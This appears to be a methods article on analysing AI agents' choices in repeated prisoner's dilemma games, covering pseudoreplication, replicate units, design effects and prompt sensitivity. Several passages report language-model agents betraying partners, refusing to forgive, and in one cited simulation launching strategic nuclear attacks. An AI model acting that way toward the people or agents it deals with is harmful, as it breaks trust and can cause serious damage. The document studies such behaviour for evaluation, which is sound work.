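# Statistical inference for AI agents' choices in repeated games

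## Repeated games and why their rounds are not separate observations

In a repeated game, the same players play a game several times in a row and see after each round what the others did. Economists have used repeated games for decades to study cooperation among people, and researchers now use them to test AI agents. Over many rounds, an agent can cooperate, exploit a partner, retaliate and make peace again.

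A language model's output is partly random, so an evaluator sees only a sample of its behaviour and must judge how far to trust that sample. The usual formulas for this require independent observations, meaning that one observation doesn't help predict another. Choices within one repeated game are not independent, and an evaluator who treats them as if they were will usually report far more certainty than the experiment supports.

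### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, and each can either cooperate or defect, which means betraying the partner for private gain. In 2025 Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used these payoffs, with the player's own points first and the partner's second:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
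|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

A player earns more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (10 points instead of 8) or defects (5 instead of 0). The partner faces the same payoffs, so two players who each follow their own interest earn 5 points each, although both would have earned 8 by cooperating.

Other numbers give the same dilemma as long as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff (here 10), R the reward for joint cooperation (8), P the punishment for joint defection (5) and S the "sucker's" payoff (0). In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of experiments with people, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) note that researchers often also require 2R > T + S. Without this condition, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily.

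A round is one play of the game. A match is a complete sequence of rounds between the same players, starting with an empty history. Economists also call a match a supergame, and in papers on language models it is often just called a "game". A condition is one setting under comparison, such as a model version, a prompt or a type of opponent.

How a match ends affects what a sensible player should do in it. Suppose both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds. In round ten, there are no later rounds to influence, so defecting is the better choice. Nothing a player does in round nine can then win cooperation in round ten, so defecting is better there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A random ending prevents this reasoning because no round is certain to be the last. After every round, the match continues with probability δ, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on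 average. Dal Bó and Fréchette credit this method to Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiments.

Grim trigger is a strategy that cooperates until the other player first defects, and then always defects. Against a partner that plays it, with the payoffs above, always cooperating earns 8/(1 − δ) points on average and always defecting earns 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation earns more when δ is above 0.4. The same payoff table can therefore favour either choice depending on δ, and a cooperation rate from a match with an announced end is not comparable with one from a match without one.

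Evaluations of language models use both endings, and some instead fix the length without mentioning it in the prompt. Akata and colleagues announced ten rounds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, told their agents that another round would very probably follow, set δ at 0.99 and stopped any match that reached 500 rounds. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the agents played thirty rounds but were told only that the game would probably continue.

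### How a language model plays

A language model normally carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the program that runs the match has to supply the past as text. In Akata and colleagues' set-up, the program sends one prompt per round, containing the payoff table written as sentences, a line for each earlier round with both players' choices and points, and a question about which option the model chooses. The program then records the answer and adds the new round to the history for the next prompt.

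Prompts vary between studies. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tried showing only the most recent rounds instead of the full log. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the options Blue and Yellow, to keep the name of the game from influencing the choice, and labels the history "for reference only, not a rule to follow".

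Whatever the wording, the history is an input. Write hₜ for the moves of both players before round t. The choice in round t is then a random draw from

P(choice | instructions, hₜ),

and a defection in round 3 is part of the input to every later choice for as long as it stays in the visible log. The rounds would be independent only if this probability were the same for every possible history and in every match of the condition. An agent like that could not reciprocate, retaliate or forgive, and those are the things most evaluators run repeated games to see.

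### Where the dependence comes from

Rounds depend on each other most directly because the agent responds to the history. Akata and colleagues matched GPT-4 with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again. Its nine later defections all follow from the partner's single defection, so they are not nine separate observations.

Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds their agents could see. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds visible and 20.6% with eighty. A longer history also makes the prompt longer, which might itself affect choices. To test this, they kept eighty rounds in the prompt in a related game, the Trust Game, but replaced all but the latest two with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried. Only the content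 of the history had changed, so the content must have influenced the choices. In 10 of the 28 pairings of model and game, however, cooperation stayed at 95% or more regardless of how many rounds were visible.

The size of this response differs between models, and the partner's moves are not always the main influence. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 ten-round matches with five commercial models. In all five, an agent's choice followed its own previous move more closely than its partner's. Part of that pattern could come from lasting differences between matches rather than from any reaction to earlier moves. Separating the two takes further work, but adjacent choices are not independent in either case.

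A second source is the players' influence on each other. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) follows one thirty-round match between two copies of Gemma-3-12B that could not exchange messages. Both cooperated for the first few rounds. In round 6 one of them defected, describing the move in its written reasoning as a way to probe the opponent's strategy. The other retaliated just as the first returned to cooperation, the first then retaliated, and the pair stayed out of step. By round 20 each agent described the other in its reasoning as unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected in every remaining round. This is a single match, picked as an illustration, but it shows how one move can determine most of both players' choices.

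For the same reason, two agents in one match are not two separate observations. If two players each cooperate half the time, independently of each other, both will cooperate in about a quarter of rounds. If they respond to each other's choices, they may both cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the rest, even though each still cooperates half the time. In larger groups, more players share the same history. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six agents pay into a common fund over ten rounds, and used the whole game as the unit of analysis because its players share a history and a lottery.

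The remaining source of dependence between rounds is anything that stays fixed for a whole match and differs between matches. Han and colleagues gave each agent a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish.", for all ten rounds. At most of the payoff scales, the model Qwen3 cooperated about 68 percentage points more often under the selfish persona, the opposite of what one would expect. If an analyst pools the two personas, an agent's ten choices within a match will resemble one another because they were all made under the same persona.

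Chance can also create such a constant. Two matches with identical prompts may open differently because the model's output is random, and the opening move then stays in the history from round 2 onwards. An ambiguous prompt can have the same effect. Han and colleagues' Arabic and Chinese prompts listed the payoffs as penalties but told the agent to maximise a reward. If a model happens to treat the numbers as points to collect in round 1, its first move enters the history, and its later choices may well be consistent with that move.

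These sources reinforce one another, so a match often settles into a pattern early and stays there. In one of Liu and colleagues' games, where players contribute to a common pot, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 45.8% of the time when it could see eighty past rounds, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between runs. If choices at that rate were independent, the standard deviation between runs of 100 choices would be only about 5 points. The 24-point estimate is rough because it comes from only three runs, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

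### An invented comparison

The standard error of an estimate is the typical amount it would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment many times. For a share p among n independent choices, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval is a range, usually about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from a method that produces a range containing the true value in 95% of such repetitions. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if there were no true difference. All three depend on n, the number of independent observations.

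Suppose an evaluator compares two versions of a model, A and B. Each plays 10 matches of 20 rounds against the same kind of partner, and the evaluator counts how many times each version defects. The numbers are invented, and these twenty matches are the running example from here on.

| Match | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version A** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
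| **Version B** | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 62 |

Version A defected in 22 of 200 rounds, or 11%, and version B in 62 of 200, or 31%. A round-level analysis, which treats every round as an independent observation, would compare the two rates with a standard two-proportion test. Over both versions together the rate is 84/400, or 21%, so the standard error of the difference, if there is no true difference, is

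√(0.21 × 0.79 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.041.

The observed difference of 0.20 is about 4.9 times that standard error. This ratio is the test statistic z, and a z of 4.9 has a p-value below 0.00001. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 28 percentage points. An evaluator might well report that the new version betrays its partners nearly three times as often as the old one, and that the difference is statistically significant.

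Most of the defections in the table come from four matches. Matches 2, 5 and 9 account for 59 of version B's 62 defections, and match 8 accounts for 18 of version A's 22. Without those four matches, version A defected 4 times in 180 rounds and version B 3 times in 140, about 2% in each case. The versions differ because cooperation collapsed in three of B's matches and one of A's. If cooperation had held in just one of those three matches, B's rate would have been about 10 points lower, at roughly 21%, a change of more than two of the standard errors that the test reported.

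Independent rounds would not produce such a table. If version B defected with probability 0.31 in each round, regardless of earlier rounds, its matches would mostly contain between 2 and 10 defections, but none of its ten matches has between 3 and 18. The z of 4.9 is calculated as if all 400 choices were independent, when the evaluator has only 20 matches. Tests that compare whole matches give much weaker evidence. Treating the rounds as independent observations is pseudoreplication, which Farrar defines in *Pseudoreplication* as a lack of independence that artificially inflates the number of samples.

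### Analysing first rounds only

Experimental economists faced this problem with human players, and much of their work avoids it by analysing only the first round of each match, before either player can react to the other. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pooled 157,170 choices from 15 papers, but most of its analysis focuses on first-round choices. They chose this focus because matches with random endings differ in length, which makes comparisons over all rounds awkward, and because behaviour in later rounds depends on earlier ones. They acknowledge that the resulting picture is "somewhat incomplete".

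How incomplete first-round data are depends on what the researcher wants to know. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play against a computer that, as the players knew, followed grim trigger. The computer would never cooperate again after a player's first defection, so a player who then returned to cooperation would earn only 15 points for the round instead of 30. In their main laboratory sample, 52% of the students did this at least once. Many players also opened with cooperation and defected later, apparently because they guessed that the match was about to end. First-round data would not show either pattern. They also would not show GPT-4's failure to return to cooperation after an opponent defected, or the breakdown of cooperation between the two copies of Gemma, which both cooperated in round one.

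Opening moves are not always independent either. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students play 23 to 77 matches each, with a new partner drawn at random for each match. Students were more likely to open a match with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, by 7 to 34 percentage points depending on the payoffs and on δ, the probability that a match continued for another round. Dal Bó and Fréchette reported results for both first rounds and all rounds, and computed standard errors that allowed for dependence within each laboratory session.

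A language model that begins every match with an empty history cannot learn from previous partners, so its opening moves under one fixed prompt are separate observations, provided that the evaluator runs the matches separately. But keeping only those moves would discard 380 of the 400 choices in the running example, and most of the information the evaluator wanted. For example, Version A's match with 18 defections may have started with two rounds of cooperation, and a first-round count would then classify it as cooperative.

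## Deciding what to estimate and what counts as one replicate

In the twenty matches of the running example, the difference between versions A and B depends on what the evaluator counts. B defected in 31% of rounds and A in 11%, but B defected at least once in 5 of its 10 matches and A in 4 of its 10. B defected more often than it cooperated in 3 matches, and A did so in 1. Anyone who picks among these counts after seeing the data can report a large difference or almost none, so the choice has to come before the first match.

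### Which rate of betrayal

Suppose an agent plays 100 matches of 50 rounds against a partner that always cooperates, and defects in 2% of the 5,000 rounds. It may have defected once in every match, say in the final round. Or it may have defected in all 50 rounds of two matches and never in the other 98. Four common measures give these results:

| Measure | One defection at the end of every match | Two matches of constant defection |
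|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds with a defection | 2% | 2% |
| Share of matches with at least one | 100% | 2% |
| Share of first rounds with a defection | 0% | 2% |
| Share of rounds with a defection, after both players cooperated in the previous round | 2% | 0% |

In the first case, the agent defects once against every partner. In the second, it cooperates with 98 partners in every round and defects against the other two in every round.

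Calculating the share of matches with at least one defection from the defection rate per round requires knowing how the rounds depend on each other. If rounds were independent, a 2% rate would produce at least one defection in 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, of 50-round matches, but neither agent's share is 64%. This share also rises with match length. At the same 2% rate and with independent rounds, it would be 33% for 20-round matches, so evaluations with different match lengths are not comparable on this measure.

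The right measure depends on what the evaluator is worried about. If each defection does a little harm and the harms add up, the share of rounds is a reasonable choice. If one act is enough to cause a disaster, the share of matches with at least one is better. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, with options that ran from surrender to a strategic nuclear launch. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare in these games but did happen. An average over all turns would dilute them with the many turns on which nobody launched anything. (Seeing no attack at all would still leave room for a true rate above zero.)

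To learn whether an agent defects first, an evaluator needs its cooperation rate in the first round or after unbroken cooperation. To learn whether it retaliates or forgives, the evaluator needs its cooperation rate after a partner's defection. These conditional rates can differ a lot between agents with similar overall cooperation rates. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments. In one tournament, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 87.6% of its moves and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85.2%, and both cooperated 99.2% of the time after a round of joint cooperation. After cooperating while its partner defected, GPT-4o-mini cooperated again 15.5% of the time, compared with 3.4% for Gemini.

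A conditional rate can be estimated only if the history it conditions on occurs, and the agent's own behaviour affects how often it does. In another of these tournaments, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. GPT-4o-mini's cooperation rate after being exploited was 16.7% there, but this comes from only six decisions. The tournament gives no rate for its choices after it defected, because the match always ended before it could move again.

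The evaluator also has to define what counts as a defection. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) recorded a defection whenever the program could not read a valid move from a model's answer after one retry. A model that formats its answers badly would then appear less cooperative. Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts. A measure of the model's intentions should use the action it chose rather than the replacement. A defection against a partner that defected first is retaliation, which many people would not call a betrayal.

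### Matches of different lengths

When all matches have the same length, averaging over rounds and averaging over matches give the same answer. With random endings they can differ. Write dᵢ for the number of defections in match i, nᵢ for its number of rounds and M for the number of matches. Weighting every round equally gives

Σdᵢ / Σnᵢ,

and weighting every match equally gives

(1/M) Σ(dᵢ/nᵢ).

An agent might play one match of 5 rounds and defect in all of them, then play another of 45 rounds and never defect. Pooling the rounds gives a defection rate of 5/50, or 10%. Averaging the two matches' rates, 100% and 0%, gives 50%. The first calculation gives the long match nine times the weight of the short one, while the second weights them equally.

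The gap between the two averages equals the covariance of match length and defection rate, divided by the average length. The covariance measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together, and it is zero when the defection rate doesn't tend to be higher or lower in long matches. Here the covariance is −10 and the average length is 25, so the gap is −0.4.

A match's length and its defection rate can be related even when a random draw alone decides when the match ends. Consider an agent that always cooperates for five rounds and then always defects. Its defection rate is 0% in a 5-round match and 89% in a 45-round match, although it follows the same rule in both. Both averages are valid here, but the round-weighted average is the defection rate across all rounds played, while the match-weighted average is the rate that a typical partner experiences over a match. An evaluator can avoid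 part of the problem by drawing the lengths in advance and using the same list for every condition, or by comparing the conditions over the same early rounds.

The choice matters more when the agent's behaviour determines how long the match lasts. Payne's 21 simulated crises ran for 329 turns in total, about 16 each, and 86% of them ended because one side knocked out the other. A model that escalates hard and wins in five turns contributes only those five turns to the data, while a patient one may contribute thirty. An average over turns therefore gives the least weight to the crises that escalated fastest, which matter most to a safety evaluator. In the two-match example, if the 5-round match was short because the agent's attacks ended it, the averaging behind the 10% figure makes the agent look safer the faster it wins. Weighting by match is the better default here, and the evaluator should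 report match length separately.

Payne and Alloui-Cros weighted each match by its number of rounds. They scored each strategy by dividing its total points by its total moves, and they calculated cooperation rates after each type of history by pooling all the moves that followed it. A 30-round match therefore counted thirty times as much as a single-round one. Where matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round and a cap of 30 rounds, about one in ten lasted a single round and about one in twenty reached the cap.

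### Finding the replicate

The unit of replication is the smallest part of an experiment that was run independently of the others under the same condition. An evaluator can find it by comparing the smallest part for which the condition was set separately with the smallest part that started afresh and influenced no other part. The replicate is the larger of the two. In the running example, the evaluator chose the model version for each match, and every match began with an empty history, so the match is the replicate and each version has ten replicates.

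Other designs lead to other levels:

| Level | What its members have in common | When it can be the replicate |
|---|---|---|
| Round | The history of the match | When every round begins with an empty history |
| Player | Each other's moves | When players never interact |
| Match | Model, prompt, sometimes a population | When every match begins afresh and the condition can change from match to match |
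| Population | Model, prompts, rules | When agents meet again, keep memories or multiply between matches |
| Prompt wording | Model | When the conclusion is meant to cover wordings that nobody tried |
| Model | Training data and methods, to some degree | When the conclusion is about language models in general |

What counts as one replicate depends on the design of the experiment, even when the measured correlation within groups is low. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Abadie and others for the point that how researchers sampled their subjects and assigned the treatment determines what they must group together, and that correlation within groups alone does not. With few groups, the estimate of that correlation is also too rough to rely on.

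### Agents that share a population

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how interaction affects identical agents. They made eight copies of one model, Qwen3-122B, with the same system prompt and settings. Half received one private briefing on how to divide a budget, and half received another. In the interacting condition, the copies talked in pairs for 30 rounds within two separate groups. In the comparison condition, they received the same briefings but never talked.

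Zheng and colleagues measured changes in the agents' personality scores, not anything about the budgets. Each agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after the 30 rounds, and its drift was the total amount its scores on five traits had moved in either direction. They averaged this drift over the eight agents to get one number per run. They had eight interacting runs and five briefing-only runs for each of two scenarios, a community grant and a company's budget for adopting AI.

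Agents that interacted drifted 0.917 points further than briefing-only agents in the first scenario and 0.912 points further in the second. That is about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale, so the change is small in absolute terms. The difference was tested with an exact permutation test, which reassigns the condition labels to the runs in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Five of the thirteen runs were briefing-only, which gives 1,287 possible assignments. In the first scenario, all eight interacting runs drifted further than any of the other five, so no other assignment gives as large a difference, and p is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the second scenario, five of the 1,287 assignments give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p is 0.0039.

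An earlier version of the analysis treated each agent as an observation, with 64 in one condition and 40 in the other, and its p-values for the same differences were below 0.0000001 and 0.000001. For these differences, the conclusion is the same whether agents or runs are counted, but that is not always so. When Zheng and colleagues compared the interacting runs of the second scenario with three runs that had neither briefings nor conversation, counting agents gave p = 0.002 and counting runs gave p = 0.0545. Only the first result is significant at the conventional threshold of 0.05.

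Three runs per condition can be too few to produce a small p-value, even when the results of the two conditions don't overlap. In another test, Zheng and colleagues switched off the component that extracts structured memories from the conversations, then ran three runs with interaction and three without briefings or interaction. In the first scenario, average drifts were 2.00, 2.25 and 3.19 in the interacting runs and 0.94, 0.69 and 0.69 in the others, yet p was 0.10. Six runs can be divided into two sets of three in only 20 ways, and a two-sided test counts both the most extreme division and its mirror image, so the smallest possible p is 2/20. Treating each agent as a replicate, instead of each run, gave a p-value of about 0.00000006 from the same data. With four runs per condition, there are 70 divisions and the smallest possible p is 0.029.

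Designs with three runs are common. *The Memory Curse* had three runs in at least some of its conditions, and *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes a default of three runs per model and condition, each with three agents and 200 rounds. Increasing each run to 2,000 rounds would not lower the 0.10 limit. A t-test on the run averages can produce smaller p-values, but only by assuming that the averages are normally distributed, and six averages are too few to check that.

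In one respect, the clone study's title is stronger than its data support. If interaction makes agents less independent, agents from the same interacting run should resemble each other more than agents from the same briefing-only run. Zheng and colleagues estimated the correlation between the drifts of agents in the same run, and the highest value, 0.129, came from a condition without interaction. The estimates for the interacting runs were −0.079 and 0.034, but each estimate comes from five to eight runs and is very uncertain. The experiment does establish that the 30 rounds change the agents. The case for treating the whole population as one replicate rests on the design, in which every agent's later prompts contain what other agents said.

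The drift may also have causes other than talking to others. In a control condition, agents worked alone, making the same number of model calls but writing private reasoning instead of messages. They drifted nearly as far as the interacting agents, and the differences of 0.230 and 0.200 had p-values of 0.14 and 0.39.

### One tournament per condition

Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments contain far more data but less replication. In most of them, 24 agents played each other in 276 matches per phase. Two were copies of an OpenAI model, two were copies of a Gemini model, and the rest followed fixed strategies such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. After each phase, strategies with above-average scores gained copies and those with low scores lost them, and the new population played the next phase. Each tournament had five phases. The language models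 made 31,949 decisions across seven tournaments, but the tournaments differed in the models, the chance of a match ending and the mix of players, so each condition was run only once.

The number of replicates depends on the claim. The models carried no memory from one match to the next, so matches against the same type of opponent under the same prompt are separate observations of how a model plays. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and GPT-4o-mini in 95.7%. Most of these matches lasted one round and GPT-4o-mini made 194 decisions in them, so chance could hardly explain the gap. The difference in forgiveness after being exploited is also a claim about play within matches. The data can support it, but the published rates pool moves and don't include match-level uncertainty.

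The OpenAI model cooperated more often than the Gemini model in all seven tournaments, so this difference also holds when each tournament counts as one replicate. If both models were equally likely to be the more cooperative one in each tournament, the probability of the same model cooperating more often in all seven would be 2/128, or 1.6%.

For claims about which strategies survive, one replicate is a whole tournament. The five phases are not separate replicates, because each population descends from the one before and an accident in the first phase affects all the others. In the tournament with the 75% ending, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16 and GPT-4o-mini died out by the third phase, although their average scores over the tournament were close, at 2.207 and 2.171 points per move respectively. A rerun could quite possibly end the same way, given how differently the two models played,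 but one tournament can't show how often that would happen.

Other conclusions rest on less evidence. In the tournament with a 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o-mini finished with three copies and Gemini with two. In the tournament where the experimenters kept reintroducing an agent that moved at random, Gemini finished with three and GPT-4o-mini with two. Payne and Alloui-Cros treat Gemini's greater success in the second tournament as further evidence that it is the more flexible strategist. This compares only two tournaments, and the models' counts differ by one copy in each.

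Such differences are sensitive to rounding. A strategy's new number of copies is its old number multiplied by the square of the ratio of its score to the average, rounded to a whole number. A strategy with two copies gains a third only when its score is at least about 12% above average, because 2 × 1.12² is just over 2.5. This rule may partly explain why no population changed in any phase of the tournament that Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as extremely stable. They also found that populations were most stable at a 25% chance of ending and less so at 10% and 75%, but only one tournament used 75%.

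Comparing behaviour between tournaments is also complicated because the populations evolved differently, so the opponents changed along with the chance of a match ending. The first phase avoids this problem in all the tournaments with the newer OpenAI and Gemini models except the last, because they began with the same 24 agents. An analyst could therefore compare first-phase matches from these tournaments under different ending probabilities and treat the match as the replicate.

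### Repeats at temperature zero

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the token it gives the highest probability. If the prompt is the same and the opponent follows a fixed rule, every match at temperature zero should therefore be identical. A hundred repeats would have a standard error of zero but provide no more information than one match. In part of the clone study, three runs at temperature zero, without briefings or interaction, gave word-for-word identical answers to a budget question.

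In practice the copies are not always exact. Didenko and colleagues describe a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical after the company changed the software so that results no longer depended on which other requests the server was processing. Small numerical differences can grow over a long task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Even at temperature zero, one agent's success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

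An evaluator can't assume that temperature-zero matches are identical, or that they are independent draws. Comparing the transcripts shows whether they are identical. If 100 matches contain only three distinct sequences of moves, a standard error that treats them as 100 independent matches means very little. Even when the transcripts differ, the variation comes from the server and does not show how the model would vary at the temperature people use. A model that opens with cooperation 60% of the time at a normal temperature may do so every time at zero. Temperature can also change the average, as Bjarnason and colleagues found when one of their agents solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero.

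If the opponent moves at random, matches can differ even when the model is fully deterministic. Repeated matches then sample the opponent's moves, and the results show how the model's fixed rule performs against those moves.

### Shared seeds

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the same seed reproduces the same random draws. Evaluators often use one list of seeds for every condition, so that match 1 under version A and match 1 under version B form a pair with, for example, the same length and the same random opponent. Ye and colleagues did this with 30 seeds per condition and compared conditions within each seed. That comparison has 30 replicates, the pairs, although there are 60 runs. Pairing usually makes the comparison more precise because whatever the seed fixes cancels out of the difference. Using one seed for every match of a single condition makes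 the comparison less precise and may produce copies of the same match at any temperature.

In more complicated designs, runs can share more than a seed. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) studied whether groups of 25 agents lose their variety of opinion when they discuss a topic. The groups ended with less variety than the same agents working alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. Each combination of model, topic and seed had one run of agents working alone and three group runs with different communication networks, all starting from the same first round of text. The 108 comparisons therefore come from 36 combinations and are not 108 separate replicates. If the agents in one solo run kept unusually varied opinions, all three groups compared with it would look less varied. The combinations also reuse the same few seeds, and each seed fixes the population of agents.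 The result is lopsided enough that it would probably hold under a stricter count.

### Prompts and models

Every match in the running example uses the same prompt. Running more matches makes the estimate for that prompt more precise but doesn't show how the agents would behave under a different one. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a short persona describing a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff, and had it play ten-round matches against a copy of itself. The agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written as plain sentences, but only 23.0% of the time when nearly the same content was written as a bulleted list. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 62 to 88 percentage points. The list also made "while staying competitive" a separate instruction, so the wording changed slightly along with the layout, but few evaluators would have expected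 either change to matter.

A small calculation shows how the two sources of variation combine. Suppose the true cooperation rate varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and results of single matches under one wording vary with a standard deviation of 30. With K wordings and m matches under each, the standard error of the average over wordings is

√(20²/K + 30²/(Km)).

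With one wording, 100 matches give a standard error of 20.2 points, and raising the number to 1,000 only lowers it to 20.0. Splitting 100 matches evenly across ten wordings gives 7.0. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result from a model fitted to real scores, where going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a measure of how well scores carry over to other test conditions only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a scale from 0 to 1.

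If both versions of a model play under the same wordings, part of the variation between wordings cancels out when they are compared. It cancels completely only if a change of wording affects both versions equally, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators can't safely assume this. Changing the format of the persona moved cooperation by up to 77.7 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 in DeepSeek-V3.2. An evaluator who compared GPT-5.2 with DeepSeek under a single format could get a very different result under another.

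If a company will deploy one fixed prompt and wants to know how the model behaves under it, one wording is enough and each match is a replicate. A claim about how a model behaves in general needs several wordings, which the analysis can treat as a random sample from a larger set. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same experiments, recommends testing a range of alternatives because two variants are weaker evidence.

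The same reasoning applies to claims about language models in general, where each model is one observation. Zheng and colleagues repeated their comparison with five further models. Averaged over the two scenarios, the interacting agents drifted further in all five, which would happen by chance 1 time in 32, or about 3% of the time. However, the five models were a convenience sample, not a random sample of all models, and some of the differences were close to zero. For DeepSeek, the interacting and briefing-only runs also used different model names on the provider's service, so that comparison may partly reflect a change of model.

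## How much information a match carries, and how many matches to run

A 20-round match provides one observation of an agent's defection rate if the agent makes the same choice in every round, and twenty if the rounds are independent. Most matches fall between these extremes, and the number of observations per match determines how many matches an evaluator needs.

### The design effect

Write Y₁, …, Yₘ for an agent's choices in a match of m rounds, with 1 for a defection and 0 for cooperation. If the agent defects with probability p in each round, every choice has variance σ² = p(1 − p). The variance of their sum is the m variances plus the covariances of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different rounds. The intraclass correlation ρ is the average correlation between two choices from the same match, so the pairs add m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing the total by m² gives the variance of the match's defection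 rate:

Var(Ȳ) = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Averaging over M independent matches divides this variance by M. If the rounds were also independent, the variance would be σ²/(Mm), so the factor in brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of rounds divided by the design effect, and the standard error grows with the square root of the design effect. With ten rounds and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the true standard error is 2.3 times the one from a round-level analysis.

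In the running example, the defection rates of version A's ten matches have a standard deviation of 0.280, and those of version B's have one of 0.466. Dividing each by √10 gives standard errors of 0.088 and 0.147, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.088² + 0.147²) ≈ 0.172.

Treating the rounds as independent gives

√(0.11 × 0.89/200 + 0.31 × 0.69/200) ≈ 0.039.

(The test in the first section used 0.041 because it assumed both versions had the same true rate.) The squared ratio of the two standard errors is about 19. The 400 choices therefore carry about as much information as 21 independent choices, roughly one per match.

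With so few matches, this calculation runs slightly high. For version B alone it gives 20.3, although the formula does not allow a design effect above 20 for 20-round matches. The reason is that the round-level variance uses B's observed rate of 31% as if it were the true one. A common estimator from the analysis of variance avoids this:

ρ̂ = (S_b − S_w) / (S_b + (m − 1)S_w).

Here S_b is m times the variance of the match rates, and S_w is m/(m − 1) times the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the rate in match i. Averaging each quantity over the two versions gives ρ̂ = 0.86 and a design effect of 17, so a match still provides only slightly more information than one independent observation.

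Several quantities are called "intraclass correlation", and using the wrong one can badly distort a design effect. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 5,180 questions about industrial maintenance, generated from 118 rules written by engineers. It reports an average correlation of 0.896 between questions from the same rule, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130. A design effect of 40 should make confidence intervals about six times as wide, but the intervals calculated by rule were only 3.2 times as wide as those calculated by question.

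The smaller factor fits their other results better. If ρ were near 0.9, a model would get nearly all of a rule's questions right or nearly all of them wrong, but on average only 18.8% of rules had an accuracy of at most 10% or at least 90%. Accuracy varied between rules with a standard deviation of about 0.22, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.2, a design effect near 10 and an effective sample of around 500. The published 0.896 is probably the reliability of a rule's average score. Statistical software often labels this an intraclass correlation too, but it approaches 1 as the number of questions per rule grows. Comparing the two standard errors, as in the running example, would reveal such a mix-up.

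### Lasting and fading dependence

The design effect formula holds for any pattern of dependence, but ρ is an average over all pairs of rounds and may change with the length of the match. If matches differ in some lasting way, two choices are equally correlated whether they are one round apart or fifty. ρ then stays the same as matches get longer, and a match is worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. This can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, a match is worth fewer than two observations even if it runs for a thousand rounds.

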